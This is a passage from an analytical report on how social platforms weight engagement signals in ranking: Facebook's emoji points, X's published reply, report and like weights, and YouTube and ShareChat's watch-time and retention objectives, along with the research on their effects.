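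Facebook's researchers looked into the complaint. In a November 2018 memo, one of them reported that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments. The researcher also examined 13 other popular publishers and sites and found that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed. Because publishers earn money from clicks, the researcher warned that some would choose to profit "at the expense of their audience's wellbeing".

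Political parties told Facebook much the same. In April 2019 two of its researchers reported on conversations with parties across Europe. The social media team of one Polish party, which the report didn't name, estimated that the new ranking had moved its posts from 50% to 80% negative. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

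These are the parties' own accounts, and it is easier for a party to blame an algorithm than to admit that it chose to be more negative. Stars and Stripes (2021), republishing a Washington Post report, compares them with an analysis by Dominik Batorski, a founder of the Polish analytics firm Sotrender. Batorski found that negative posts became more likely to be shared widely after 2018. But Civic Platform, one of the two main parties, had already turned more negative in 2015, when it lost power, and the other, Law and Justice, became more positive on its main page after 2018. He counted only official pages, and much of the parties' online fighting happens elsewhere. His data support the claim that the incentive changed, but it remains doubtful how much the big parties' official pages responded to it.

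Manheim and Garrabrant call this adversarial Goodhart. Publishers and parties didn't need to know the weights, because anyone who posted often could see which posts did well. Facebook had kept the weights secret and had said in 2017 only that reactions would count "a little more than Likes", as Social Media Today reported.

### What the internal studies found

In November 2019 Facebook researchers found that "angry", "haha" and "wow" reactions appeared more often on low-quality news, misinformation, toxic posts and anti-vaccine content than on other posts about politics and health. A July 2020 report said that the more "haha" reactions a political post received, the less likely its viewers were to consider it trustworthy, important or good for their community. Other internal memos described misinformation, toxicity and violent content as "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

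The news reports don't give the size of these differences. The comparisons also show only which posts attracted the reactions, not how many more people saw a false story because an angry face was worth five points instead of one.

Angry reactions were a small share of the total. According to a 2020 document, users left 429 million of them a week, compared with 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. At five points each, angry reactions would have contributed about 2 billion points and love reactions about 55 billion. Any harm must have come from angry reactions concentrated on particular posts, which would hardly show up in an average across the whole feed.

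The angry face was also an ambiguous signal. When a user asked for a "dislike" button, Zuckerberg replied publicly that people could use the angry face. A researcher pointed out in December 2019 that the ranking at that time counted an angry face as four times stronger evidence than a like that the user wanted similar posts.

### From five points to zero

Facebook lowered the emoji weights in stages:

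| Period | Angry | Love | Sad | Haha and wow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch in early 2018 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Later in 2018 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, until the autumn | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From about October 2020 | 0 | 2 | 2 or 1 | 1.5 or 1 |

The reports differ on the last row. Merrill and Oremus report that love and sad rose to two likes, which would leave "haha" and "wow" at 1.5. The report on Canal Meio, which describes the internal announcement, lists love and a newer "care" reaction at 2 and the other three at 1. In all the accounts, angry went to zero.

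Until then, Facebook had given every emoji the same weight, treating a strong response as a sign of value whatever kind of response it was. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* rightly criticises the Post's headline for suggesting that Facebook had singled out anger for a bonus, though Techdirt is wrong that only anger dropped to four points in 2018.

In 2019, employees proposed separate weights for different emotions, but the company turned the idea down. One employee explained that "the voice of caution won out", since Facebook would be passing judgement on emotions. Others had argued that anger is a core human emotion and may be essential to protests against corrupt governments. According to Merrill and Oremus, the company changed its decision because further research showed that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts. The final proposal, in July 2020,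 followed a discussion with the communications department about whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

After the change, Facebook's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and according to one document, user activity was unaffected. This is the best evidence that the old weight had done harm and that Facebook could have removed it earlier with little loss of activity. But the same revision altered other weights and stopped counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each. Merrill and Oremus don't give the size of the improvement or explain how the data scientists separated the effects of these changes.

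Facebook was slower to change the parts of the formula that earned more points. In early tests, reducing downstream MSI for political and health posts cut the spread of false content, and the company adopted that change in spring 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, proposed extending it to other subjects, Zuckerberg was open to a test. But Stepanov wrote in her memo of the meeting, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook was therefore using MSI both to rank posts and to decide which fixes to the ranking it would launch.

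Facebook set other weights to promote new features. Live video could count up to 600 times as much as other posts, which one document linked to "ultra-rapid virality for several low quality viral videos". Facebook capped the multiplier at 60 after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021.

### Did the measure meet its own goals?

The new ranking mostly worked for the business for about a year. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz cites a later internal note in which time spent looking at the feed rose, along with revenue. The two accounts may be based on different measures of time.

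Despite gains elsewhere, Facebook had found by April 2018 that MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India. By the end of September, it was showing more video in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI "was no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions".

According to one memo, posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy and meaningful to people than posts from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys in summer 2018, many users said the quality of their feeds had gone down.

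### Facebook's reply and the question of cause

A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because the ranking had already taken likes, comments and shares into account. She said MSI was based on significant internal and external research, and that before launch the company had run three tests of the new scale, at different strengths, on subsets of users. Facebook (2021) also told the US Senate that it judged its staff on many goals, including safety, and wouldn't consider a team successful if its changes increased both engagement and problematic content.

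Facebook's tests are better evidence that it was careful than that the formula was harmless. A trial on a subset of users can show how those users respond to a different order of posts, but not how publishers will behave once the formula ranks everyone's feed, because most of their audience is still on the old formula during the trial.

Facebook's spokespeople pointed out that political divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before the company existed, and that polarisation hasn't risen everywhere Facebook is popular. Both are good arguments against the idea that Facebook is the main cause of polarisation, but the internal researchers had made a narrower claim, that the ranking rewarded attacks and falsehoods.

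Outside researchers have had trouble testing even that. In *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022) studied the pages of more than a thousand local parties in the United States. In the first half of 2019, total shares of Republican posts doubled relative to Democratic ones, although Democrats posted more often, and nothing similar happened on other platforms. But the shift came in autumn 2018, many months after the January launch, and the researchers say only that a link to the algorithm is possible.

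*Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues, 2024) tracked 1,231 news sites from 2017 to 2020. Engagement with them fell until the end of 2017 and then rose until early 2020. Around the 2018 turning point, the gap between what liberals and conservatives read widened, and the average quality of the news they read declined. The timing fits the new ranking, but Fraxanet and colleagues say their data can't separate the ranking's effect from that of outside events. Sites outside their news sample followed a similar path.

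Experiments can separate the two, but the published ones came late. In autumn 2020, academics working with Facebook removed reshares from some users' feeds. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization* reports that the only significant effect was that these users knew less about the news. The result applies to the algorithm of that autumn, when Facebook had already reduced downstream MSI for political posts and was setting the points for the angry reaction to zero. Publishers also had no reason to change what they posted, because everyone else's feed still had reshares.

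Later work more firmly supports the more basic point that ranking changes alter what people see. *How Facebook's Algorithmic Tweaks Affected Engagement with News URLs over Time* (Bruns, 2026) describes a conference paper by Fabio Giglietto on about 130,000 links that Americans shared over six years. Click rates stayed roughly flat, while views per share varied considerably. High-quality news gained views from the third quarter of 2020, when Facebook penalised partisan sharing, but the old pattern returned once the company relaxed the penalty.

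*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) follows 40 American news organisations for nearly a decade and concludes that later changes to the feed substantially reduced the visibility of news. Reactions to sports, entertainment and retail pages didn't fall similarly. When reactions to news recovered, the gains went to low- and medium-quality outlets rather than the best ones. The study infers visibility from reactions, so it can't fully distinguish people seeing less news from people reacting less to the news they saw.

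## X's published ranking weights

The social network X publishes its ranking weights, whereas Facebook's points became public through a leak. X, then called Twitter, released part of its ranking code in March 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company. In August 2026 it made a much larger release that included the weights for its current system. Researchers compared the feed with what users say they want in 2023 and 2024, but their results predate the 2026 weights and don't apply directly to them.

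### From predictions to a score

When someone opens the "For You" feed, the system gathers a few thousand candidate posts. According to the notes to a May release of X's code (X, 2026), some come from accounts the person follows and others from strangers, and one model, based on xAI's language model Grok, ranks them all. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, counts about sixty predictions that the model makes for each post. Most are probabilities, such as the chance that the person will like the post, reply to it, copy its link or report it. A few are amounts, such as how many seconds the person will spend looking at it. The ranking code combines the predictions in a weighted sum. The model learns to make the predictions from users' behaviour, while the weights are set in a configuration file.

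Twitter's 2023 formula worked in the same way with ten kinds of engagement, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) note in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. The *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a web page that explains the formula, gives the example of a tweet with a 20% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply. The like adds 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10 to the score and the reply adds 0.05 × 13.5 = 0.675. The reply therefore adds nearly seven times as much as the like, even though the user is four times as likely to like the tweet as to reply.

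### The weights of 2023 and August 2026

The Russian news report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) dates the new configuration to 13 August 2026. *X published the real rules of reach*, by the marketing agency Foreground Digital (2026), reproduces the weights, and its main figures match those in *A Like Is Worth 0.5*.

| Predicted action | 2023 weight | Ratio to a like | August 2026 weight | Ratio to a like |
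|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 27 | 5 | 10 |
| Reply that the author then answers | 75 | 150 | not listed | |
| Copied link | not listed | | 20 | 40 |
| Each second of viewing | not listed | | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Report | −369 | −738 | −234 | −468 |

The ratios between the weights matter more than their sizes, because doubling every weight would leave the order of posts unchanged. Relative to a like, a reply lost almost two thirds of its weight between the two releases, and a report lost more than a third. X had also replaced the model that makes the predictions, so we can't tell from the ratios alone how much less replies affect the feed.

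Early readers of the 2023 code disagreed about the reply weight. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, put a reply at 27 retweets, or 54 likes, twice the ratio in the table. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* mentions that the company had already edited the file once since releasing it, which may explain the difference.

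The August list also gives 5 points each to quoting a post and sending it in a private message, 4 to following the author, 1 to reposting and 0 to visiting the author's profile. The negative weights include −58.8 for muting the author, −43.2 for tapping "not interested" and −31.2 for blocking the author.

### Why one report doesn't cancel 468 likes

After the August release, many people repeated the claim that one report cancels 468 likes, a figure that comes from dividing 234 by 0.5. The claim is mistaken because the formula uses the predicted chance that a particular viewer will like or report a post. It has no term for the likes or reports the post has already received.

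The figure of 468 means that if the predicted chance of a report rises by 0.1 percentage points, the predicted chance of a like must rise by 46.8 points to offset it. The penalty is small when the chance of a report is at more ordinary levels. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a report lowers a post's score by 0.0234, which a 4.7% chance of a like offsets.

According to a comment in X's code, the weights reflect both how much X values an action and how often people take it. Suppose people like 5% of the posts they see and copy the links of 0.1%. If both actions had a weight of 0.5, likes would add 0.025 to an average post's score and copied links 0.0005, too little to affect the order. With a weight of 20, copied links would add 0.02.

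Foreground Digital concludes from this comment that a forwarded post does not "pay out like forty likes". That is correct for counts, but whatever the reason for the weight, one more expected copied link across many viewers still adds as much in the formula as 40 more expected likes. Because each weight combines value and frequency, outsiders can't work out how much X values an action. For example, blocking someone is a stronger step than muting them, yet it has little more than half the weight.

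A coordinated reporting campaign could still hurt a post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that reports might affect the model's training or the company's moderation, which are both outside this formula.

### Two invented posts

This example compares two posts that could fill the same place in one user's feed. It uses invented probabilities and the weights from August 2026, and it sets the other terms to zero.

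| Predicted action | Weight | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10%, worth 0.0500 | 4%, worth 0.0200 |
| Reply | 5 | 1%, worth 0.0500 | 4%, worth 0.2000 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01%, worth −0.0234 | 0.03%, worth −0.0702 |
| **Total** | | **0.0766** | **0.1498** |

Post B ranks higher even though the user is three times as likely to report it and less than half as likely to like it. Its lead comes entirely from replies. The reply weight, like Facebook's points for comments, is the same for an insult as for a thank-you. Post A would rank higher only if the report weight were more negative than −600 or the reply weight were below 2.56.

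The report term can still decide a post's score: a report chance of about 1 in 2,340 would cancel everything Post A gains from likes and replies. But a large weight also magnifies prediction errors. If the model estimated Post A's report chance at 0.03% when it was really 0.01%, the post would lose more than half its score.

Viewing time has the smallest positive weight on the list, but the weight applies per second, and people can look at a post for many seconds. If the model expected the user to spend 19 seconds longer on Post A than on Post B, Post A would gain 0.076 and move ahead. 125 seconds of viewing would add as much as a like predicted with certainty. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the real contribution also depends on how the model scales its predictions.

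When two people follow each other, a bonus raises the reply weight for their original posts from 5 to 20 before the code adds up the terms. If the user and the author of Post B followed each other, the post would score 0.7498, five times as much. The bonus helps only if the model predicts a reply, so it favours conversation between mutual followers rather than their posts in general. X had made a related change in July, when it boosted people's replies in their friends' comment sections, as Moon (2026) reported in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*.

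### What happens after the sum

The weighted sum doesn't settle the order by itself. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes five adjustments that follow it:

1. The code squeezes negative scores into a narrow band just above zero. Those posts stay below all the others but keep their order among themselves.
2. It can lift one little-seen post to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place. In August the post needed fewer than 1,000 views and an author with fewer than 1,000 followers.
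3. It reduces the scores of repeated posts by the same author. The first keeps its full score, the second 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%, with a floor of 25%.
4. It multiplies posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. Replies and reposts from followed accounts get the same reduction.
5. It rearranges roughly the top 150 posts for variety, by penalising posts that are too similar to each other.

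These adjustments can reverse a ranking that the report penalty did not change. If Post B came from a stranger, its score would fall from 0.1498 to 0.1124, still ahead of Post A. If it were also that author's second post in the batch, its score would fall to 0.0702, and Post A would rank first.

A separate set of rules determines whether the system shows a post, hides it behind a warning that the user has to tap through, or drops it. The ranker selects 50 posts for a feed of 35, so there are replacements for the ones the rules remove. Unlike the report weight, these rules are constraints, so a dropped post stays out of the feed however many replies the ranker predicts.

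X applies stricter rules to posts from authors the user doesn't follow. Following an author removes 26 of the checks, so a post can reach the author's followers while X drops it from everyone else's feed. One reason is that X tunes some of its spam detectors to catch as much spam as possible, so they also catch harmless posts. Removing a harmless post matters more when the user has chosen to follow its author.

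### Changes since August

In October 2026 Musk announced new models that better predict how long people will look at a post and whether they will read it to the end. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026), X did not explain how it would introduce the models or how much they would count relative to existing signals. Better predictions can reorder a feed even if every weight stays the same.

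The weights have changed too. Peter Mick, who reads each release of the code with the help of the AI model Claude, lists several changes up to early December. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, gives this sequence for "not interested":

| Date in 2026 | Weight | Change from the weight before |
|---|---|---|
| August | −43.2 | first published |
| Late September | −47.52 | 10% stronger |
| Mid-October | −52.272 | 10% stronger |
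| Early November | −53.07 | 1.5% stronger |
| Early December | −55.72 | 5% stronger |

Two steps of exactly 10% look more like manual adjustments than new estimates of how much a bad recommendation harms users. Mick describes the latest step as increasing the penalty for "not interested", and over that one week it did. But the weight of a like has risen from 0.5 to 0.708 since August, so one "not interested" is now equivalent to 79 likes, down from 86. The report weight is still −234, so its ratio to a like has dropped from 468 to about 331.

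X has also started to deal with people who write posts to suit the formula. It now labels posts that push readers to reply, share or click, and according to X, a post labelled as fishing for replies gets no credit for predicted replies. Mick thinks this rule is probably in force, but one of the switches that control it isn't in the public code. The code also contains a rule, currently off, to detect what X calls "negativity". It would take 70% off the scores of strangers' posts with more than seven reposts per 100 likes. Under both rules, engagement counts as a sign of value in some posts and as a warning in others, which a single fixed weight can't do.

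### Engagement compared with what users say they want

None of the published weights applies to whether the user was glad to see a post. Milli and colleagues tested how much that matters in February 2023, shortly before Twitter released its first code. They recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their engagement-ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

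The table gives the main differences between the ranked and chronological feeds. Each is measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how much tweets in the chronological feed varied.

| Measure | Difference in the ranked feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
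| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets in the ranked feed, but they wanted its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. The ranked feed's tweets also expressed more anger, and the gap was larger among political tweets, at 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform, so it was succeeding by one of the company's measures while showing people political tweets they wanted less.

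Milli and colleagues then built a third feed. They scored about twenty tweets for each person, giving a tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want more, and kept the top ten. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and less politically hostile than those in the engagement feed. But almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed, and readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

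Users were content to see their opponents insulted. Their stated preferences are also a proxy, and they leave out the effect on everyone else. A variation of the ranking broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, which greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more tweets from their own side.

The experiment with twenty tweets can't show what would happen if a platform ranked all of its posts this way, because engagement-based ranking had already selected about half of those tweets. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The main comparison covers the whole system, including which tweets it retrieved from accounts users didn't follow, so it can't isolate the effect of the weights.

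It is unclear whether a platform would lose much by giving stated preferences more weight. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Tiziano Piccardi and others in which moving hostile posts down the feed did not reduce users' likes and shares.

### Engagement compared with users' values

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (August 2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues examined more broadly whether the feed matches what people care about in life. They surveyed 715 American users in September and October 2024 on 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature, and used a language model to classify posts by the values they expressed. Among posts from accounts that people followed, they measured which values made a post more likely to reach the For You feed.

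They then compared the order of each person's values with the order of values in the posts, using a correlation that runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The posts available from followed accounts matched people's values moderately well, at 0.30. The values the ranking favoured correlated at −0.15 with people's own. The ranking promoted posts about following rules, security and tradition, and demoted posts about caring and dependability. Since every post came from an account the person had chosen to follow, strangers' posts can't explain the mismatch.

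The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a second study, the figures were −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People tended to like and repost things that fitted their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlations were 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats, perhaps because people often reply to argue. In the 2023 formula, a reply had 27 times the weight of a like, so someone who argues with a post would see more posts like it, argue again, and so on.

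This is a plausible account of how a proxy fails, but it rests on little data. The researchers had 961 labelled acts of engagement from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which suggests about 65 replies. They also say the mechanism still needs a causal test. The cut in the reply weight, from 27 likes to 10, could have provided one if X had published measurements from before and after.

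*Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), makes two claims that the study doesn't support. It says users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but likes and reposts in the study showed the opposite. It also says the feed drifts further from people's interests as the algorithm gets better at reading their behaviour, which a study at one point in time can't show.

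The article mentions one possible remedy, a browser extension the team built that re-ranks feeds by the values people say they hold. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested this kind of re-ranking in experiments with 141 and 250 people. Users set a weight for each value, and the resulting feeds matched their values and differed substantially from the engagement-ranked ones. The ranking is still a weighted sum, but the user chooses the weights. Ziv Epstein, the lead researcher on the 2024 survey, told Stanford HAI that the approach is not a cure-all, because such feeds might do little more than echo people's tastes.

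In a 2023 experiment, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned active American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Neither audit had changed what people saw over such a long period. Switching from the chronological to the ranked feed increased engagement and made users' political opinions more conservative. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram had found no political effect from switching off the ranking. The X result shows that a feed's ranking can affect opinions, but not which of its weights, if any, caused the change.

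### What the published code leaves unknown

The August release was far more complete than the 2023 release, which lacked the data and key settings, as CSMaP noted. According to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which quotes a TechCrunch report, outsiders can run parts of the system, and a new tool lets frequent posters download a file listing any labels on their account or posts.

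Nobody outside X can confirm from the published code alone that X runs it. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that Musk promised in July 2026 to invite third parties to check this once the company finished a security review. There is some reason to want that check, because Musk promised in 2023 to keep the published code up to date, and Social Media Today reported in January 2026 that X had never done so. The frequent releases since August are a clear improvement.

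Even an exact copy of the code would not include the model's predictions for real users. Without knowing how often the model predicts a reply or a report, and how accurate those predictions are, a reader can't tell which terms decide the order of a typical feed. For example, a weight of 20 on an action that almost never happens may affect the order less than a weight of 0.004 on every second of viewing.

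The release also explains little about how X chose the numbers. It documents only one change from start to finish, the bonus for people who follow each other. For the others, readers can see, for example, that a weight moved from −47.52 to −52.272, but not what problem X was trying to solve or whether users were happier afterwards.

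## Video feeds that optimise time spent

X gives a second of viewing the smallest positive weight on its list, but video platforms have made viewing time a main goal of their ranking. YouTube adopted viewing time in 2012 to replace a worse measure, and has since added surveys and a learned ranking formula to make up for what it misses.

### From clicks to minutes

Until 2012, YouTube's suggestions favoured videos that attracted clicks. In a post that year titled *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube conceded that this had rewarded videos for getting clicked rather than for keeping people watching, and gave cleavage in thumbnails as an example. In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube vice-president, describes a tennis fan who looks for Wimbledon highlights and clicks on one video after another, only to find somebody in a bedroom talking about the match each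 time. A formula that counts clicks scores each of these unwanted videos as a success.

YouTube switched to ranking videos by watch time, the number of minutes people spend watching. It made the change first for suggested videos, then announced it for search. The new ranking also favoured suggestions that led to longer viewing sessions, including whatever the person watched afterwards.

Views immediately fell by 20%, while total viewing time rose. YouTube accepted the fall because it no longer believed that more views meant happier viewers. It made a similar assumption about watch time, writing in a post, "If viewers are watching more YouTube, it signals to us that they're happier". The company also had commercial reasons. In the same post, it noted that households watched several hours of television a day, that YouTube had "a lot of growing to do", and that more watching meant more revenue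 for creators.

Some creators had already started making shorter videos so that more viewers would reach the end, or longer ones to get more watch time. YouTube told them that neither approach would necessarily work, because the ranking measured what a video added to the whole viewing session. Watch time is harder to game than clicks, since people who click on a misleading thumbnail won't keep watching for 20 minutes.

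### What the minutes leave out

Watch time doesn't measure whether people were glad they watched or what they gave up to do it. Goodrow admits to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking. Both alternatives involve watching other YouTube videos, and he doesn't mention losing sleep.

To deal with regret, YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts the time spent on a video as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives it four or five. According to Arab News, the aim was to prevent the bad feelings that can follow hours of uninspired viewing. Three invented evenings show how the two measures differ:

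| Evening | Watch time | Valued watch time |
|---|---|---|
| One cooking lesson, rated five stars | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Random clips, rated two stars each | 90 minutes | 0 minutes |
| Funny clips until 1 a.m., rated four stars each | 90 minutes | 90 minutes |

The survey corrects the problem on the second evening but not the third. Its questions are about individual videos, and a person can enjoy every one and still wish they had gone to bed at midnight.

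Most viewers never fill in a survey, so YouTube trained a model to predict what they would have answered. YouTube checks the model against real answers held out from training, but these come only from people who responded. Those who ignore surveys may feel differently about what they watch.

Satisfaction can also be the wrong goal. YouTube acknowledges that a video claiming the Earth is flat may leave someone very satisfied. The company therefore demotes "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking its rules, whatever viewers say about it. Demotions that began in 2019 cut by 70% the time Americans spent watching borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to.

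Outsiders can't easily tell how much weight YouTube gives the surveys. YouTube's current description, *Recommendations*, lists viewing behaviour, likes, dislikes, subscriptions and surveys without giving their weights. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", but by 2019 the company was also tracking total time on the site. The Mozilla Foundation argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of well-being.

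### YouTube's learned ranking function

YouTube used to combine its predictions in a formula whose settings it tuned with an automated search. Every new signal added a setting, which made the search harder. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a replacement that learns how to combine the signals. YouTube launched it first on the page where people watch videos, then on its home page and in Shorts, its short-video feed.

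A large model still predicts what the viewer will do with each video, such as whether they will click and how long they will watch. A much smaller neural network, with roughly 10,000 parameters, takes those predictions along with some facts about the viewer and the video. It then estimates three things:

- the chance that the viewer clicks the video when they reach it in the list
- the chance that they leave the list at that point instead
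- the *lift*, which is how much more satisfaction the system expects from now on if they click than if they leave

The ranking score is

click chance / (click chance + leaving chance) × lift

Wu and colleagues show that sorting by this score gives the highest expected total if people go down the list one video at a time and if what happens next depends only on which video they click. The invented example below shows why the chance of leaving matters.

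| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Click chance | 20% | 10% |
| Leaving chance | 20% | 2.5% |
| Lift | 3 | 4 |
| Click chance × lift | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| **Ranking score** | **1.50** | **3.20** |

Video A has a higher expected gain on its own than video B (0.60 against 0.40), but it drives away a fifth of the people who reach it. With A on top, 60% of viewers go on to B, so the total expected gain is 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.84. With B on top, 87.5% go on to A, and the total is 0.40 + 0.875 × 0.60 = 0.925.

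The network learns from the past few days of viewing on about 1% of YouTube's traffic. YouTube then ranks videos with the updated network, collects new data and trains it again. Now and then the system moves a random video to the top, which shows how people respond to videos it would not have chosen.

YouTube tested the parts in live experiments lasting about a week. The outcome was the company's own measure of long-term satisfaction.

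| Change tested | Effect on satisfaction measure | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First version replaces the old formula | +0.21% | +0.04% to +0.38% |
| Add the leaving chance to the score | +0.66% | +0.60% to +0.72% |
| Treat leaving the list as worth nothing | −0.46% | −0.49% to −0.43% |

These percentages are small, but on a site of YouTube's size they affect a lot of viewing. People who leave a list of suggestions often return through the home page or a search, so leaving has some value. When the researchers set that value to zero (the last row), satisfaction from the watch page's own suggestions rose by 0.2%, but satisfaction across YouTube fell. Pan and colleagues would call this a scope fault, because the reward covered only one page.

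The finished system has the same fault on a larger scale, since the value it assigns to leaving counts only later satisfaction on YouTube. If a viewer closes the app to sleep or see a friend, the system counts the benefit only if it leads to satisfying viewing later. A week-long experiment also can't show whether people are happier with their viewing after a year.

### Keeping the trade-offs stable

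YouTube also has secondary objectives, which Wu and colleagues don't name. At first the system multiplied the lift for each one by a fixed weight and added it to the main lift. But changes elsewhere in the system altered the weights' effect. If a new model's predictions for a secondary objective vary twice as much as the old model's, the same weight has twice the influence on the ranking. Engineers often had to search for new weights after adding a feature or changing the network.

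The system now recalculates the weights as it trains. It moves some videos to the top at random and measures how well the combined score correlates with those videos' actual results on each secondary objective. Engineers set a minimum for each correlation, and the system picks the weights that meet every minimum while changing the main ranking as little as possible. With only one secondary objective, it can find the weight by solving a quadratic equation.

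Before this change, one revision of the network moved a secondary objective by 13.15%. Afterwards the same revision moved it by 1.46%, which the researchers consider small for that measure. The method keeps a trade-off where the engineers set it, but they still have to choose that setting through live experiments. Each minimum applies to a correlation, so it doesn't guarantee that the objective itself stays above any particular level.

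### ShareChat chooses weights by whether users return

The Indian company ShareChat kept the weighted sum but changed how it picks the weights. Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, worked with two short-video platforms that each had more than 160 million monthly users. A model predicts nine kinds of behaviour, such as liking, sharing and viewing, and the ranking adds up the weighted predictions. The researchers chose all the weights together and judged them by a longer-term "North Star" goal, such as whether users keep coming back.

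They first gave 4.5 million users randomly varied weights for three weeks and recorded what happened. They could then estimate how an untried set of weights would perform by counting users with similar weights more heavily. This let them compare many settings without a separate live trial for each.

Whether a user comes back is a noisy signal, so small improvements are hard to detect. Suppose half of all users return on a given day, and better weights would raise that from 50% to 50.05%. A comparison of two groups of a million users each has a margin of error of about 0.14 percentage points, nearly three times the effect. Shrinking the margin to the size of the effect would take about 7.7 million users in each group.

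Reweighting adds more noise, because only users whose random weights were close to the new ones have much influence on the estimate. If one user has half of the total influence, the estimate is about as reliable as one based on two people. Jeunen and colleagues adjusted their confidence intervals for this, and in simulations the best adjustment reduced the data needed for trustworthy intervals by a factor of about 60 on average. Even so, ShareChat's recorded data were consistent with a 300% increase in retained users, which no change to a ranking could plausibly cause.

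Jeunen and colleagues also replaced retention with a "learnt reward", a measure fitted to the company's past experiments to identify the better option as reliably as possible. They chose weights using a cautious lower estimate of this reward instead of the best guess, because the highest estimate is usually partly due to luck. Using the lower estimate guards against what Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart, and Jeunen and colleagues cite Goodhart's law as their reason for it. It protects against random error in the estimate, but not against a badly chosen goal.

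Each platform then compared the learned weights with its existing ones for two weeks. The table gives 95% intervals for the change:

| Measure | Platform A, 6.4 million users | Platform B, 10 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Users returning the next day | −0.05% to +0.07% | +0.01% to +0.25% |
| Time on the platform | −0.07% to +0.34% | +0.08% to +1.14% |
| Users with many positive interactions | +0.07% to +0.30% | −0.07% to +0.51% |
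| Learnt reward | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.03% to +0.51% |

The method raised the learnt reward on both platforms, as it was designed to. On Platform A, though, there was no detectable change in retention, the goal the learnt reward stood in for. On Platform B, both retention and time spent rose. Jeunen and colleagues call this an important improvement to users' experience, but neither experiment asked users about their experience. Retention was also a fairly short-term goal, since it measured whether people opened the app the next day.

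### When engagement and benefit go together

In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) use a mathematical model to argue that a platform may not have to give up much engagement to serve its users better. On each visit, the platform suggests two items, and the user picks the one they prefer or leaves. Popular items are worth 1 to everyone, on average, and leaving is worth 0. Niche items are worth −1 to most people and a great deal to a few. The model adds a random amount, different each time, to represent the user's mood.

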